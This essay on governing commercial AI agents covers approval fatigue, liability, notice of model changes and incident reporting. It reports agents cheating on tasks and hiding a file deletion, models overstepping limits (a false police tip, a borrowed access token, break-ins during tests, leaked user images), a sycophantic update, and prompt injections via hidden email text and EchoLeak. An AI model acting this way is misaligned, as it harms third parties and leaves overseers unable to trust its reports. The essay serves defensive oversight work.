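Approval only helps if the reviewer pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people were careless.

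In an experiment, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks with Claude Code, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

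Anthropic had a reason to want this result because it was making the automated check its default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A clerk would also find "pay $600 for a $60 kettle" easier to judge than a programming command. But none of this explains why the testers became less careful over time, and a clerk who reviews hundreds of refunds a day would probably tire in the same way.

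The best response is to ask people less often. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single step. The Cloud Security Alliance describes agents that ask people to approve a plan or a batch of actions, then carry it out without asking again. A clerk could check a list of all 80 buyers of a faulty kettle and approve their refunds together. The agent then has to stay within the approved plan, which software can enforce by comparing each payment with the list.

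AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends pausing only for decisions that human judgment might change. Reviewers should get enough context and a time limit, and someone else should take over if they are unavailable. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, even when its automated check is on.

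### Liability for an act the customer could have stopped

If a retailer's clerk approves a bad refund, the agent's vendor will probably argue that the retailer is to blame. This makes a hook, which lets the retailer approve or stop the agent's actions, riskier for the retailer than a log. A clerk who clicks "approve" has made a decision, while a retailer that receives a log may not have read it. Even if nobody clicked "approve", the vendor could point out that the retailer had a stop button and didn't use it.

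The strength of that argument should depend on what the customer could see and how long it had to act. A clerk who approved "Refund order 5512: $600" should have noticed the amount, but if the vendor designed the request to show only "Refund order 5512", the clerk couldn't tell from it how large the refund was. It would hardly be fair to blame the retailer for failing to stop the agent when a live stream gave it seven seconds to react. AWS recommends logging the time of each approval and the reviewer's identity. Recording what the reviewer saw as well would help settle such disputes.

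As with logs, the contract can keep the vendor liable for its own faults. The vendor could fairly ask for something in return, such as protection from claims when the customer's software wrongly blocks a refund or halts a run.

A business that turns down a free approval step takes a risk because, like Air Canada in Moffatt's case, it would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care.

### Which actions justify a mandatory hook

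Requiring a check before every tool call would add cost and fatigue for little benefit. The journal article *Agentic Accountability* proposes deciding how much oversight each action needs based on what is at stake and whether the action can be undone. Its four tiers run from full automation to prohibition. The examples in this table illustrate the same approach.

| Action by the retailer's agent | Can the retailer undo it? | What is at stake | Suitable control |
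|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to an order | Yes | Very little | Log only |
| Refund $60 | Sometimes, by asking for the money back | Little, unless it happens often | Limits on each refund and on the daily total |
| Refund $5,000 | Sometimes | A lot | Approval by a clerk |
| Email 40,000 shoppers | No | Privacy and reputation | Software check of the contents and recipients, then approval |
| Delete the order database and its backups | No | The business | No access |

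Small actions can add up to a large loss. No one would require a hook for a single $60 refund, but 1,000 wrongful refunds cost $60,000. Software that counts payments can catch this pattern, which a clerk who sees refunds one at a time may miss.

The argument for making vendors provide a hook is strongest for actions that are costly, hard to undo and harmful to people outside the contract, such as the email to 40,000 shoppers. The retailer can cap refunds at its payment processor without the vendor's help, but if the vendor's servers send the email, only the vendor can hold it while the retailer checks it. The shoppers whose addresses might leak had no say in the contract, so the retailer's willingness to do without a hook shouldn't decide whether the vendor must provide one.

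A right to connect checking software would do little for a florist, who has none. The florist would benefit more from a working stop button and from approval requests that are on by default for risky actions. Vendors don't always document a stop button, as was the case with IBM's watsonx agent. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Providing a stop button would also take vendors little extra work, because they have to be able to stop their own software anyway and would mostly need to give customers access to that control.

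## What notice should customers get when the underlying model changes?

What a retailer learns about its refund agent from logs, tests and approvals applies to the agent as it was at the time. If the vendor changes the model a week later, the retailer may unknowingly rely on evidence about a different system.

### Changes a customer may never see

At least seven kinds of change can alter how an agent behaves, and most of them leave the product's name and price alone.

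| Change | Example in the refund agent | Does fixing the model version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The vendor replaces one developer's model with another's | Yes, until the old model retires |
| Update behind an unchanged name | The developer retrains the model and keeps the name | Yes |
| Routing to a cheaper model | Short complaints go to a smaller model | Only if every request has to use the fixed version |
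| Edited system prompt | The vendor adds "resolve complaints quickly" to the standing instructions | No |
| Altered safeguards | A new filter blocks complaints about knives | No |
| New tools | The agent can now issue store credit | No |
| Infrastructure fault | A server error garbles some answers | No |

Some of these changes are routine. OpenAI says in its *Model release notes* that it tunes how long each ChatGPT model thinks before answering and will continue to adjust these settings. Users would see the same model name before and after an adjustment.

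### Pinned versions

A pinned version is a fixed model version that a customer keeps using until the customer chooses to switch or the developer retires that version. Developers often let customers pin a version by putting a date in the model's name. A business that asked OpenAI for "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" got the version from August 2024, while one that asked for "chatgpt-4o-latest" got whichever version was current. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, has a setting called "Stay on this version", according to an answer on Microsoft Learn.

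Only the company that calls the model can pin it to a particular version, and in a finished product that company is the vendor. A retailer using HubSpot's Breeze can't choose the model or its version. Vendors have some good reasons to keep this control. They write their instructions and tests around a particular model, so a vendor that supported four model versions and three versions of its own harness would have to check twelve combinations after every change. But a vendor could let customers delay an upgrade by a month, which would usually mean supporting only two versions at once.

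### How much a change can matter

The best-known early evidence comes from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. The cheaper GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

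The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. If a business's software was built to take bare code, it would have stopped working, even though GPT-4's code itself hadn't become worse.

The comparison was possible because OpenAI kept both versions available. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that instead asked ChatGPT the same questions every day and every month to catch changes between the dated versions.

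On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It began to reverse the update three days later. OpenAI said its usual tests had looked good and none had specifically checked for sycophancy, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. A refund agent with the same fault might give a refund to any shopper who insisted.

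Later that year, in August and early September, three server faults made some of Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not intended to change its models. One fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Pinning Sonnet 4 would not have protected a customer, because the faults were in the servers rather than the model version. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, and users' complaints took weeks to sort out because the three faults overlapped.

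Current models also differ widely, even within one company's range. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and each model tries every variant five times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

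Suppose the vendor of the refund agent moves from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money. If the agent has a target for closing complaints quickly, a model that is prone to cheating might mark some as resolved without refunding anyone. Gray Swan didn't test refunds, so its 62.8% figure isn't a forecast for this agent, but the retailer would still want to know about the switch.

Other changes matter very little. The UK AI Security Institute tested three successive OpenAI models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences that small could easily be due to chance. So a customer can't assume a new model is better or worse, and has to test it or rely on someone who has.

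### Detecting a swap from outside

Researchers have developed statistical tests that can reveal whether a company is serving the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes one that compares the company's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

Suppose an auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the company and has a trusted copy of the model answer each one 99 times. The auditor scores how typical of the model each answer is, then ranks the company's answer among the 100. If the company is using the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so about 20 of the 200 should fall in the bottom tenth. If 45 do, the company is almost certainly not using the same model.

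*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers companies that try to avoid detection by mixing answers from the real model and a substitute, or by using the real model only for questions they recognize as tests. The rank-based test is designed to work with prompts that look like normal traffic, which makes it harder to recognize.

Honest companies can also serve the same model in many legitimate ways, which an overly sensitive test would mistake for cheating. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to allow for this variation. Its false alarm rate stayed within the set limit for all 26 ordinary honest services tested, and it could detect when a substitute model produced 10% of answers, using a few hundred requests. The requests cost cents, and scoring the answers took a few minutes of computing.

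A small business could afford that, but most customers of hosted agents can't use the tests because they require a copy of the model that the auditor can run. Nobody outside the developers and their cloud partners has one for the leading GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A customer could save a set of answers and compare them with later ones, but this would show only that something had changed, not whether the first set came from the promised model.

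With a finished agent, the customer also sees the model's output only after the vendor's instructions and software have shaped it. A difference in the test results might come from an edited system prompt rather than a new model. The vendor could state in one sentence whether the model had changed, but neither that notice nor the test would show whether refunds had become less accurate. To find that out, the retailer would need to test the agent's work.

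### What it takes to check a new version

Suppose the current agent handles 95% of refunds correctly, and the retailer wants to know if the new version has fallen to 92%. At 5,000 refunds a day, that would mean 150 more mistakes every day. The usual formula for the number of runs needed on each version is:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value of a is 1.96 if the retailer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and b is 0.842 if it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The result is:

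n = 2.802² × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,060

The retailer therefore needs about 1,060 runs on each version, or 2,120 in total. If it has both versions for 15 days, the period GSA's clause uses for minor versions, it has to make about 71 runs a day on each. With 30 days, the period for major versions, it needs about 35 a day on each.

Grading is likely to be the main cost. If a clerk takes 20 seconds to decide whether the agent handled a case correctly, 2,120 cases take almost 12 hours. The retailer can reduce the grading by testing both versions on the same past emails. If only the old version handles 4% of the emails correctly, and only the new version handles another 1% correctly, about 430 emails are enough. But the vendor has to offer a test mode so that the agent doesn't pay those shoppers twice.

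A florist that handles ten refunds a day would need 106 days to collect 1,060 new cases, so neither notice period would be long enough for it to detect a three-point fall. It could detect a fall from 95% to 80% with about 73 cases per version, which would take just over a week to collect, but it would have to rely on someone else's test for smaller changes.

The vendor is in the best position to run that test. If 10,000 customers each made 2,120 runs, they would make more than 21 million in total, mostly to answer the same question. The vendor could make 2,120 runs once and send every customer the result. Large customers would still want to check their own policies and unusual cases, and small ones would at least have the vendor's figure.

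### What vendors promise now

Published policies mostly concern retirement, when a model stops working. The table covers OpenAI's current policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Microsoft's *Model retirements*, and what happened in ChatGPT.

| How the customer gets the model | Notice or minimum availability | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, general models | At least 6 months' notice | Can be shorter for safety or compliance reasons |
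| OpenAI's API, specialized and image models | At least 3 months' notice | Same |
| OpenAI's API, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | OpenAI advises against using them for critical work |
| ChatGPT | 15 days' notice for GPT-4o and three other models in early 2026 | Some business uses got longer |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days' notice for public models | Customers on cloud platforms may not get an email |
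| Microsoft's cloud | At least 12 months' availability, then 6 more for existing customers | Dates can vary with the type of deployment |

(An API is the connection through which a company's software calls the model directly.)

ChatGPT users got much less time to move off GPT-4o than businesses that called the model directly through the API. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, with no changes to the API for the time being. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. The last API versions of GPT-4o retire on January 14, 2027, eleven months after most ChatGPT users lost it.

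Providers also do not always meet their minimum notice periods. OpenAI announced the January retirement on October 14, giving three months' notice, although its policy sets six months for general models. It lists no safety or compliance reason. A customer on OpenAI's community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

OpenAI has also changed the policy itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* did not include image models in the three-month group, and OpenAI had recently given users of two older image models six months' notice. By November, OpenAI had added image models to that group, and it gave users of gpt-image-2 three months. Customers have no claim to these notice periods beyond the developer's current policy, unless a contract gives them one.

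Anthropic gave about six months' notice when it announced the retirement of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in the first half of 2025, but its five notices in 2026 each gave 60 to 62 days. It partly makes up for this by publishing the earliest date it might retire each current model. A vendor that builds an agent on Claude Fable 5.2 today knows it can keep the model until at least November 9, 2027.

Anthropic emails customers that use a retiring model through its own API. It tells customers on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves, and Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own dates. Two vendors that use the same Claude model could therefore have to move their customers to a new model on different days.

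Vendors can also discontinue the software around an agent's model. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI gave customers 180 days to leave Agent Builder, its tool for designing agents. One replacement it suggested, workspace agents, is a more finished product than Agent Builder, in which businesses designed the agent's steps themselves.

None of these retirement policies covers changes to system prompts, safeguards or routing. Customers therefore get the longest notice for retirements, which they would all detect anyway because their requests would start to fail.

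### Changes that can't wait

Advance notice is sometimes impossible. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer that day because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

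No notice period would have helped, but a vendor that had already tested its agent on Claude Opus 4.8 as a backup could have switched the same evening, because Anthropic's other models kept working. The vendor should then have told its customers, since the switch would itself have been a change of model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. A similar order against a year-old model would probably stop far more agents.

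The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day under the same name but with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic notifies the user. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 already used this kind of routing for some cybersecurity and biology questions at launch. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that the model had become worse.

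A business that requested Fable 5 by name in both June and July would therefore have got different behavior, and sometimes a different model. For a hosted agent, the notification presumably goes to the vendor's software, so the retailer hears about it only if the vendor passes it on.

Vendors often could give advance notice of security fixes but shouldn't. Suppose criminals discover a sentence that makes a vendor's refund agents pay any claim, and they use it 200 times a day to get $60 each time. If the vendor gave 30 days' notice of the fix, its customers would lose $360,000 in the meantime, and other criminals would learn that the weakness was still open. Anthropic plans to start deploying protections as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards).

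But this only justifies making the change before telling customers. Once the fix is in place, the vendor can tell them that it altered a filter at 2 p.m. and that they may see more blocked refunds, without explaining how the attack worked. There also needs to be some limit on what counts as urgent, or vendors could describe any inconvenient change as a safety measure. In August, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when it had to retire a model early for safety or compliance reasons. Its November policy keeps the exception but no longer includes that promise.

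### Matching the notice to the change

A single notice period would be too long for a security fix and too short for a new model. The periods below are a proposal, so customers would be entitled to them only if a contract or law adopted them.

| Change | When to tell the customer | What to provide |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or an update behind the same name | 30 days before | Both versions' names, the vendor's test results, and access to both |
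| Routing to another model | 30 days before it starts | The rule for choosing a model, and the model's name in each log |
| System prompt edit that affects actions | 7 days before | The intended effect, without the full text |
| Looser safeguards | 30 days before | What the agent may now do |
| Stricter safeguards | 7 days before, or the same day if urgent | What the agent may now refuse, and what happens to refused requests |
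| New tool that can change something | Before the customer switches it on | The permissions it needs |
| Emergency withdrawal | The same day | The replacement, if any, and how to pause the agent |
| Infrastructure fault | As soon as the vendor confirms it | The dates and, where possible, the affected runs |

Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, so a vendor that had to give customers 30 would have about a month to adapt its agent before telling them the date. Thirty days would also give a medium-sized retailer time to run the test above. New tools need no fixed notice period if they stay off until the customer wants them. Banks might need longer notice than the table lists, since DORA already requires suppliers that support their critical functions to report developments that could affect the service.

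Vendors have good reason to put small edits in a searchable change log and send direct notices only for changes that affect what the agent does with money, data or messages. If a vendor edited its system prompt three times a week and sent a notice each time, customers would get more than 150 notices a year and would soon stop reading them.

A new model or version should trigger a notice automatically, however small the vendor expects the effect to be, because vendors can misjudge which updates are important, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Edits to system prompts are harder to handle, because someone has to decide whether each edit affects the agent's actions. The vendor could run a fixed set of test cases before and after each edit, and send a notice if the agent acts differently in more than, say, 1% of them. It would have to test each version more than once, since the same version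 can act differently from run to run.

Delay can also harm customers. If a new version cuts mistakes from 5% of refunds to 3%, a retailer that handles 5,000 refunds a day would have 3,000 avoidable mistakes during a 30-day wait. The vendor could avoid this by offering the new version on the first day and letting customers switch when they like. It would then have to wait 30 days only before forcing them to switch.

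Running two versions costs money, and Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones. This objection is weaker for a vendor that calls a developer's model, because the developer normally keeps the old model running throughout its own notice period. The vendor still has to maintain two sets of instructions for a month. It could charge for a longer overlap, much as OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to businesses that want to keep a retired model.

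A vendor can't give advance notice of a change that the developer makes silently, but it can pin the model version where the developer allows this and run a small set of test refunds every day to catch other changes. A retailer or florist choosing between agents could ask each vendor whether it does either. A vendor that already runs the tests would have little reason not to share the results.

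## Which incidents should a vendor report to its customers?

A vendor that runs test refunds every day will sometimes discover a failure, such as an agent that has been paying claims it should have refused, and must then decide which customers to tell. Customers who get a notice about every failure will stop reading the notices, but if the vendor tells only those who have already lost money, others may lose money the same way. A useful rule is to tell the customers who could act on the news, for example by pausing the agent, checking past refunds or warning shoppers.

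### Whom the incident affects

| Affected party | Example | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|
| This customer | The agent emails one shopper's address to another shopper | Tell the shopper, pause the agent, look for similar emails |
| Another customer of the same agent | Thieves use forged emails to get refunds from a florist | Search its own inbox for the same trick, and ask for photos for a while |
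| The vendor's own systems | An intruder copies the passwords that agents use for payment accounts | Replace its password and check recent payments |
| Nobody yet, because the model failed in a test | The model gets around a spending limit | Make sure its payment processor enforces the limit |

A retailer has the strongest claim to a report when an incident affects its own shoppers or money, because it will have to answer to those shoppers. It also has a good claim when the victim is another shop that uses the same vendor's agent. If thieves steal $3,000 from a florist by emailing its agent, the retailer's logs won't show the theft, but the same emails would probably work on the retailer's agent.

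When something goes wrong in the vendor's own systems, whether the vendor should tell the retailer depends on what the intruder or fault could reach. The retailer needs to know quickly if an intruder could read the retailer's logs, use its passwords or alter the agent. It doesn't need to know about a break-in at the vendor's payroll office, because it can do nothing about it. The vendor should also quickly report faults in its records, such as the gaps in Copilot's audit logs that Microsoft chose not to tell customers about.

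Test failures are the hardest incidents to judge. Developers design many tests to make models fail, so one failure may mean little to a retailer. A failure matters more if the model is already on sale and failed while doing something that customers' agents also do.

### Whom the law protects

The customer's clearest legal right to hear about an incident comes from the GDPR. Under Article 33, a processor (here, the vendor) must tell the controller (the customer) about a breach of personal data "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. If a retailer's agent sends one shopper's address to another shopper, the vendor has to tell the retailer even if the vendor considers the leak harmless, because judging the risk is the retailer's job. The retailer must notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at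 risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches.

Article 33 of the GDPR doesn't require a vendor to tell a shop about a $240 refund for a $60 kettle, or about a leak of another shop's data. US state data breach laws generally require a service provider to tell the business that owns the data about a breach. But these laws mostly cover details such as Social Security numbers, so a shopper's address and purchase history might not be covered.

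DORA requires banks and other financial firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisors. The first report is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. DORA sets no deadline for the vendor to tell the bank, but the bank's contract must require the vendor to help with incidents, either free or at a price agreed in advance. For critical functions, the contract must also set out the vendor's reporting duties, so a bank has good reason to insist on a deadline of a few hours.

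The laws written specifically for AI mostly require reports to authorities.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Vendor of a high-risk system | National authority, or the AI Office if the vendor also developed the model | A "serious incident", such as a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
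| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| SB 53 (California) | Developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with a very large amount of computing | State Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that injures someone | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
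| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developer of frontier models | The state | A similar safety incident | 72 hours |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect a year later. Both mainly cover catastrophes. If forged emails cost 200 shops $3,000 each, neither law would require the vendor to report the $600,000 loss. Any report that was required would go to the state, and customers would have no right to a copy.

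Article 73 is also narrow. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) dates it from August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, whose requirements don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. The paper also points out that only harm triggers the duty to report, so a security breach alone isn't enough. If a hacker controlled a vendor's hiring agent for a week but did no serious harm, the vendor would not have to report it under Article 73.

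Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a customer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the vendor, but the vendor has no matching duty to warn its other customers. The main exception is Article 20. If a vendor has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules, it must correct, withdraw or disable the system and inform the customers concerned. This could help a retailer whose hiring agent turned out to be much less accurate than stated in its instructions, but it wouldn't help with a refund agent.

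### What the 2026 cases involved

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties and said its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). OpenAI declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people (The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*). Most of the 53 images had since come down (Pandey, *OpenAI Says AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT User Images Online*).

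OpenAI also disclosed that agents had reached public websites during research. An incident can therefore start inside a developer's own work and still expose a user's data, so it makes sense to sort incidents by whom they affect rather than where they began. A business whose staff upload product photos to ChatGPT would want to know whether any of the 53 images were its own, and it can't learn that from a public announcement of the total. The vendor should notify affected account holders directly, while a public statement is probably enough for everyone else.

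Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several cases in which Claude models had taken actions they shouldn't have on other organizations' websites. The best known involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was running an automated test in which it made up and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

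Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", though they told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. It also describes a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

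The news was useful to Anthropic's customers because any business could have built an agent on Haiku 4.5, even though the police were not a customer in this test and no customer lost anything. A retailer whose agent fills in suppliers' web forms could add a rule against submitting them, or require a clerk's approval.

In another case from Anthropic's report, during ordinary work on a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token (a kind of digital pass) from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. A customer who learned of this could check which passwords and tokens its own agent can read, since the agent might use one that nobody meant it to have.

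Other test incidents are harder for customers to learn from. Anthropic reported on July 30 and September 9 that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A retailer's agent works under different conditions, so the break-ins are weak evidence of what it would do. The causes Anthropic found may be more relevant. Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

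In October, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources and IT systems among those reached. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached some data, including meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages, but said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026).

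If an intruder copied customers' contact details from a sales system like this one, those customers could warn their accounts staff about fake invoices in Anthropic's name. A retailer that buys its refund agent from another vendor probably has no account with Anthropic, so it would not need to act. It might still want its vendor to say that the intrusion had not affected the agent, so that it doesn't have to ask.

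The leaked images, the false police tip and the Cathedral intrusion don't seem to be critical safety incidents under California's law, since they apparently injured nobody and weren't close to catastrophic. The leak of users' images might count as a serious incident under the AI Act, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the report would go to the AI Office rather than to customers. The GDPR could require OpenAI to tell a business directly if OpenAI handled the leaked images on that business's behalf. OpenAI would have to tell people with personal accounts only if the leak put them at high risk.

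### When the clock should start

Anthropic didn't discover the false police tip until September 28, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Bot Mutiny. That was 72 days after the model sent it. If the police had been entitled to notice within 72 hours of discovery, the deadline would have been October 1, 75 days after the tip. GSA's drafts also counted the 72 hours from discovery.

The police say they were told on October 7, and Anthropic says it was October 8, which makes it day 81 or 82. Anthropic said it told them as soon as it had finished its technical review. It would have been about a week late if "discovery" means the first sign of an incident, but on time if it means the end of the investigation. A contract that counts the notice period from the first credible sign prevents a long review from delaying the notice.

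Even a very short reporting deadline does little good if the vendor takes months to notice the problem. Suppose a refund agent starts wrongly paying ten $60 refunds a day, and the vendor finds out after 72 days and tells the retailer three days later. The retailer has lost $45,000, only $1,800 of it after the discovery. If the vendor had checked every run within a week and still taken three days to send a notice, the loss would have been at most $6,000.

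Requiring vendors to look for failures would work better than counting the reporting deadline from the incident itself, because a vendor can't report something it doesn't know about. Each report should state when the incident happened, when the vendor found it and when it told the customer, so that customers can compare how long vendors take to notice failures. Large searches are feasible, since Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts when it investigated the cybersecurity tests.

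Outsiders can't be relied on to notice an incident first. The model left the name and contact fields of the police form empty, so nothing in the tip identified its source, and a spam filter is unlikely to detect that a tip came from an AI company's test.

Late discovery also affects how long everyone should keep records. A vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days can't use them to investigate an incident discovered on day 72. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the AI Act's six-month minimum may be too short for slow attacks, such as one that plants false information in an agent's memory a little at a time.

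### What a report should contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of incidents into three types. System factors come from how the developer or vendor built the agent, contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, and cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handles information or chooses and carries out actions. They use "cognitive errors" only to describe visible mistakes and don't assume that agents think like people.

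The refund obtained with hidden white text involved all three. The vendor's software didn't remove the hidden text, the shopper's email contained a false claim of pre-approval, and the agent treated that claim as if it came from the retailer. A report that named only the malicious email as the cause would leave out what the vendor can fix.

To find such causes, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports include redacted logs, the exact versions of the model and the system, and what each tool let the agent do and see. Vendors and developers should keep fuller records, such as complete logs, change logs and any errors the tools returned, in case an investigator asks for them.

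Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, would also record several items that matter in attacks on agents: what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, whose identity it used for each tool call, and how much freedom it had in practice as well as by design. For example, if the retailer believed a clerk was approving every large refund but someone had turned approvals off, the vendor should report that.

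EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public notices explained what had happened but not exactly how and why the agent had followed the instructions. Without those details, customers and other outsiders had little basis for judging whether the fix was adequate.

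Most customers need less information than an investigator would. A retailer mainly wants to know which of its refunds to check and whether it can safely leave the agent running. The table gives an invented example, in which the vendor discovers the hidden-text trick on May 18.

| Item | First notice, May 20 | Full report, June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Hidden text in emails led the agent to skip the photo check | Same |
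| Period affected | From about May 4 | May 2 to May 19 |
| This retailer's runs | At least 12, listed by run ID | 31, listed by run ID, with redacted logs |
| Versions | Agent version 12 | Agent versions 11 and 12, both on the same model version |
| Tools and data | Payments | Payments and order records; no sign that data leaked |
| Cause | Not yet known | The vendor's filter removed hidden text from web pages but not from emails |
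| Remedy | The agent asks for a photo with every claim | Filter fixed on May 19; photo rule lifted on June 2 |
| What to do now | Check the 12 refunds | Check the other 19 |

The list of runs is the most useful item for the retailer. Without it, a clerk would have to search all the refunds from those 18 days, which is about 90,000 at 5,000 a day. The vendor can produce the list only if its logs record enough about each run, which is another reason to decide what to log before anything goes wrong.

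### Early warnings and false alarms

Vendors can reasonably object that early reports are often wrong. If a retailer pauses its agent for a day because of a false alarm, its clerks might have to spend 28 hours handling 5,000 refunds. A vendor also damages its reputation needlessly if it blames its own filter and later discovers that the retailer's settings were at fault.

Reporting in stages deals with much of this. The vendor tells the customer early what it knows and what to do, marks the cause as unknown, and sends the rest later. Existing laws work this way. Article 33 of the GDPR lets companies supply information in phases, and Article 73 of the AI Act accepts an incomplete first report. Under DORA, a bank sends an initial report, an intermediate one within 72 hours and a final one about a month later.

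Customers may need to hear about an incident before the vendor finishes investigating it. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked user images, it expected its review of their behavior to take months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). A user whose photo was online would have wanted to know well before the review ended.

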